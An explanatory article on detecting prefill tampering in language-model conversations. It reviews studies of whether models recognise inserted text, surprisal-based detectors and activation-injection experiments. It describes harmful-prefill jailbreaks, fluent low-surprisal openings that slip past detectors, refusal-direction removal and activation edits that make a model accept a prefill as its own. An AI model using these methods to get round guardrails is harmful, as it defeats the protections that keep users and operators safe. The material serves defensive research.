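A company testing its own model should pass genuine and altered conversations through the same software and check the raw requests for differences. It also needs genuine examples of the same kind as the altered ones. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of transcripts in which an AI agent took seriously harmful actions, but the researchers had no transcripts of Opus 4.5 really behaving that way, so they couldn't tell how often it would have disowned its own misconduct.

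### Few models report tampering unprompted

A service can't rely on the model to report tampering. Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in each of many conversations and asked 14 models to estimate how likely it was that someone had inserted it. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, giving a replaced turn a higher estimate than an original one about 80% of the time. When the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies.

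In one test conversation, the researchers replaced a turn with a passage about an unrelated software library. When asked, Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 100%. When told to continue, it ignored the passage and returned to the original subject. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier post about this research by Africa, Souly and colleagues, described the ability to detect tampering as shallow and inconsistent.

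Even the best detectors were poor at locating the inserted words. Opus 4.6 scored only 0.12 out of 1 at picking out the inserted sentences. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged one sentence of a 13-sentence insertion. A positive detection may justify a closer look at a turn, but it doesn't show which parts to remove.

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) tampered with replies while models were writing them, replacing each "the" with an unrelated word, such as "scarf". The model then continued from the altered text. Replies from the 19 open-weight models often became incoherent or kept returning to the odd word. Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of replies remarked on the word, but fewer than 0.1% overall attributed it to a substitution. More common explanations were a typing error, a joke by the model or a mistake in the user's question.

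A model that does recognise inserted text may behave differently as a result, so prefill awareness can also distort safety tests built on prefills.

### Asking a model about harmful answers

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) sent 1,085 harmful requests to ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They ran the requests with and without a harmful prefill at the start of the reply. After each reply, they asked the model, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" In a separate version, they asked whether anyone had tampered with the response.

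They summarised the answers to the first question in a recognition gap:

Δ = P(claim | no prefill) − P(claim | prefill)

A claim is an answer in which the model says it intended the reply. If a model claims 90% of its ordinary replies and 30% of its prefilled ones, the gap is 60 percentage points. Comparing the two rates matters because a model that denies intending every reply would have a low claim rate after a prefill even if it couldn't recognise prefills. Qwen3 4B, for example, claimed only 5.5% of the harmful answers that prefills produced, but its gap, like those of the other smallest models, was slight or negative.

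When a prefill changed whether the model refused, the ten models described an average of 25.3% of the prefilled replies as intended. Qwen3 14B had the largest gap, at 74 points, but still described 12.7% of its prefilled replies as intended.

In this comparison, the ordinary reply was typically a refusal and the prefilled one a harmful answer. A model could therefore do well by claiming refusals and disowning harmful answers, even if it couldn't tell which replies it had written. Nguyen and colleagues tested for this with harmless prefills on unrelated subjects. Across all the requests, the gaps for Qwen3 8B and 14B fell from 22 and 42 points with harmful prefills to within a point of zero with harmless ones, so these two models were apparently judging harm. The two Gemma models kept gaps at least as large as before, so they were reacting to something else, perhaps the mismatch between the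 text and the request.

When asked the second question, the three largest Qwen models nearly always denied that anyone had tampered with their replies, with or without a prefill. This doesn't strictly contradict their answers to the first question, since a model could say something by accident without outside interference. But a defender who asked only about tampering couldn't have used these models' answers to detect a prefill.

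### What changes a model's answers about itself

The models' explanations suggest that their answers depend on refusal training. When Llama models said a reply was not theirs, about half their explanations cited a breach of policy, and Gemma models cited a failure of their safety protocols about as often. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by removing the refusal direction from six models. The recognition gap fell to within 6 points of zero in all six, while scores on a general knowledge test changed by at most about 2 points.

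Removing random directions also narrowed the gap in the four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. In Qwen3 14B, it narrowed the gap about as much as removing the refusal direction did. The evidence is clearest for Gemma 3 27B, where removing a random direction left an average gap of 17.6 points, close to the original, and removing the refusal direction left a gap of 2.4 points. Refusal therefore accounts for much of the models' ability to disown harmful replies, but other parts of the network contribute. Someone who edits an open-weight model to stop it refusing will probably also damage this ability.

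The researchers then trained nine models to claim their ordinary replies and disown the prefilled ones. Each of three training methods widened the gap in every model with at least 8 billion parameters, mainly because the models claimed more of their ordinary replies. The training didn't carry over to the question about tampering. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap on that question shrank from 12.7 points to 5.3 or less.

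The training also made most of the models more vulnerable to harmful prefills. The attack success rate rose by as much as 28.6 points, in Gemma 3 27B. When the researchers scored the replies with a larger judge model, the rate rose for every model and method, with one small exception. They suggest this happens because the parameters are shared, so training on the follow-up answer also changes how the model continues a prefill.

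Nguyen and colleagues recommend relying on an independent guardrail, such as an output monitor, rather than on self-reports. The largest model they trained had 32 billion parameters, so the side effect may differ in larger models.

### How surprising the text is

Instead of asking the model, a defender can calculate how likely it was to write the text. The surprisal of token xₜ is

sₜ = −ln P( xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ )

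The unit is the nat. A token that the model considered certain has a surprisal of 0, and one with a probability of 0.1% has a surprisal of 6.9. Entropy measures how uncertain the model was before anyone chose the token:

Hₜ = −Σᵥ P( v | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ ) · ln P( v | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ )

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. In the earlier desk-lamp example, the four possible first tokens had probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%. Their surprisals are 0.5, 1.4, 2.3 and 3.0, and the entropy is their probability-weighted average, about 1.0 nat. When a model samples at a temperature of 1, surprisal should therefore be about equal to entropy on average. Inserted text often has a much higher surprisal.

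Suppose a model's own text averages 0.5 nats per token on a certain kind of request, and someone prefills ten tokens that average 4 nats. The model would typically have given each of its own tokens a probability of about 61% and each inserted token about 2%. A detector that flags any ten-token opening averaging more than 2 nats would easily catch this one. The table compares it with other openings, and all the numbers are invented.

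| Ten-token opening | Surprisals | Average | Flagged above 2 nats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | About 0.5 each | 0.5 | No |
| Inserted text in an unfamiliar style | About 4 each | 4.0 | Yes |
| A developer's harmless JSON prefill | 1.4 for the brace, 4.3 for each of nine tokens in a private field name | 4.0 | Yes |
| A fluent harmful opening | 6.9 for the first token, 0.4 for each of the rest | 1.1 | No |
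| The model's own text with one rare word | 8 for the rare word, 0.3 for each of the rest | 1.1 | No |

The harmless JSON looks as foreign as the inserted text in the second row, because the model couldn't have predicted the company's private field name. The detector correctly identifies the JSON as text the model didn't write, but the developer has done nothing wrong. A service that blocked every surprising opening would block many ordinary format prefills.

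The fluent harmful opening escapes detection because only its first token, "Sure", is unlikely. The agreeable phrase after it is a natural continuation. A detector that flagged any reply containing one very surprising token would catch this opening, but it would also flag the model's own text in the last row.

Attackers can also choose openings with low surprisal. Nguyen and colleagues generated many of their prefills with a method that ranks candidates partly by how likely a language model is to write them. They did this to make the attacks work better, but it would also make the openings harder to detect.

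A detector that ignores the temperature setting may mistake a model's own text for inserted text, because text sampled at a temperature of 2 contains many tokens that were unlikely at a temperature of 1. Similarly, if a schema forces an opening brace that the model gave a probability of 1%, that token has a surprisal of 4.6 nats, although nobody prefilled anything. Surprisal can therefore reveal logit bias and forced formats as well as prefills, but it doesn't distinguish between them.

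To set a threshold, a company needs samples of its customers' usual prefills and of its model's own replies at every permitted setting. It also needs the probabilities from the exact model that supposedly wrote the text. Software that runs the model can calculate these as it processes the conversation, but an outsider can get them only if the interface returns probabilities for supplied text.

### What happens after the inserted text

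Tampering also makes the text that follows harder for the model to predict. In all 19 models in Cetoli's experiment, the eight tokens after each substituted word had a higher average surprisal than in an untampered reply, by between 0.06 and 0.54 nats. The model with the largest rise, gpt-oss-20b, remarked on the odd word in only 13% of replies, while Qwen2.5 14B, with a rise of just 0.18 nats, remarked on it in 46%. A rise doesn't show that the model identified the word as not its own, because a sentence with "scarf" in place of "the" is harder to continue whoever wrote it.

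*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) tested authorship more directly, using fluent replies. Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then processed all the replies as though they were in its own assistant turn. Every model's predictions had the lowest entropy on its own replies, so the result doesn't depend on one model writing more predictable prose.

The difference grew with model size, from essentially none in models with about 2 billion parameters to 0.1–0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no difference. In OLMo 3, for which the researchers had versions from each stage of training, the difference appeared after supervised training on example replies.

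To find out how surprisal affects later entropy, the researchers added single tokens of varying surprisal to fixed contexts. The change roughly followed

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

H is the entropy before the token, S is the token's surprisal and H′ is the entropy after it. The constant a, which sets how strongly the model reacts to a token that is more or less surprising than expected, was similar for chat and web text. The constant β was close to zero for web text but strongly negative for chat, where the model became more certain even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

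Suppose, with invented values, that a is 0.2, β is −0.3 and H is 1 nat. The entropy falls to 0.7 nats after a token with a surprisal of 1 nat, but rises to 1.3 nats after one with a surprisal of 4 nats. A run of predictable tokens therefore makes a chat model steadily more certain, and an insertion can interrupt this process.

The model can react this way even to its own words. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B to describe haggis and saved the first few words of its answer. They then asked it to think of any food and prefilled the reply with those words. The later text had higher entropy than when the same words followed the request about haggis. The same happened with seven other subjects. A chat model tends to settle on a topic before it starts writing, and the prefill conflicted with that choice. High entropy can therefore mean that the text doesn't fit what the model was going to write,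 regardless of who wrote the text.

G. and Lindsey suggest that this sensitivity could become a defence against prefills, but they haven't built or tested one. An average difference of 0.1 to 0.4 nats may be too small to classify a single short reply reliably.

### Why a model's answer may not match its predictions

G. and Lindsey found that Llama 3.1 70B did not base its answer about authorship on the same sense of surprise. They had the model answer a question and then report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. Between the answer and the report, they replaced the model's stored intermediate results for the user's question with those for a different question.

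In one version, the model had freely chosen a food, and the researchers swapped in the stored results for the request about haggis. The model then reported a prefill, although there had been none. The swap had this effect in all eight subject areas, though not at every point where they tried it. In the reverse version, they prefilled an answer about haggis and then made the stored question match it. Before the swap, the probability that the model reported a prefill was between 56% and 99% in the five areas tested. Afterward, it was 16% in one area and below 1% in the others.

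The model apparently compared its answer with a plan stored alongside the user's question, and did so only when it had to report. To test whether the comparison used surprise, the researchers split the effect of the swap into two parts. The part along the internal directions representing surprise and entropy didn't change the report, while the rest changed it as much as the full swap did.

A model can react strongly to inserted text and still claim to have written it, partly because separate mechanisms seem to produce the reaction and the claim. A probability check may therefore catch tampering that the model's answer misses, and vice versa. The evidence for separate mechanisms comes from one model and simple prompts, so a company would need to measure how often the two methods fail together on its own model.

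### Concepts injected into activations

Someone who runs a model can also tamper with its activations, which leaves no inserted words to find. Lindsey (2025, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*) added the internal pattern for a concept, such as "bread", to a Claude model's activations while it was answering. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. At the best injection strength and location, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. It did not report an injected thought in any of 100 trials without an injection.

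A second experiment connects this ability with prefills. Lindsey prefilled the model's answer with an odd word and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the matching concept into the activations before the prefilled word, the model more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the word didn't have this effect. The model evidently checked the word against its earlier activations, consistent with the comparison G. and Lindsey later found in Llama. Someone who controls the activations can therefore make a model accept a prefill as its own.

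Noticing an injected concept and noticing an inserted word seem to be different abilities. In Opus 4.1, injections worked best about two thirds of the way through the network in the first experiment and just over halfway through in the second. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found further evidence in two large open-weight models. They injected nothing, but prefilled an odd word, such as "Bread", where the model would have acknowledged the instructions. Neither model claimed to detect an injected thought.

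When Lederman and Mahowald injected concepts, the models often detected something unusual but couldn't identify the concept. Qwen3 235B reported an injection in up to 54% of the usable replies, depending on the injection location, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Three quarters of its specific wrong guesses were "apple".

Some of the reports were a different kind of false alarm. At many locations, an injection made Qwen as likely to say that a different model had received one as to say that it had. Even at one of the better locations, with a strong injection, it said 29% of the time that it could feel hands. A defender who asks a model about its activations should therefore include questions whose correct answer is plainly no, because a general tendency to say yes could otherwise look like detection.
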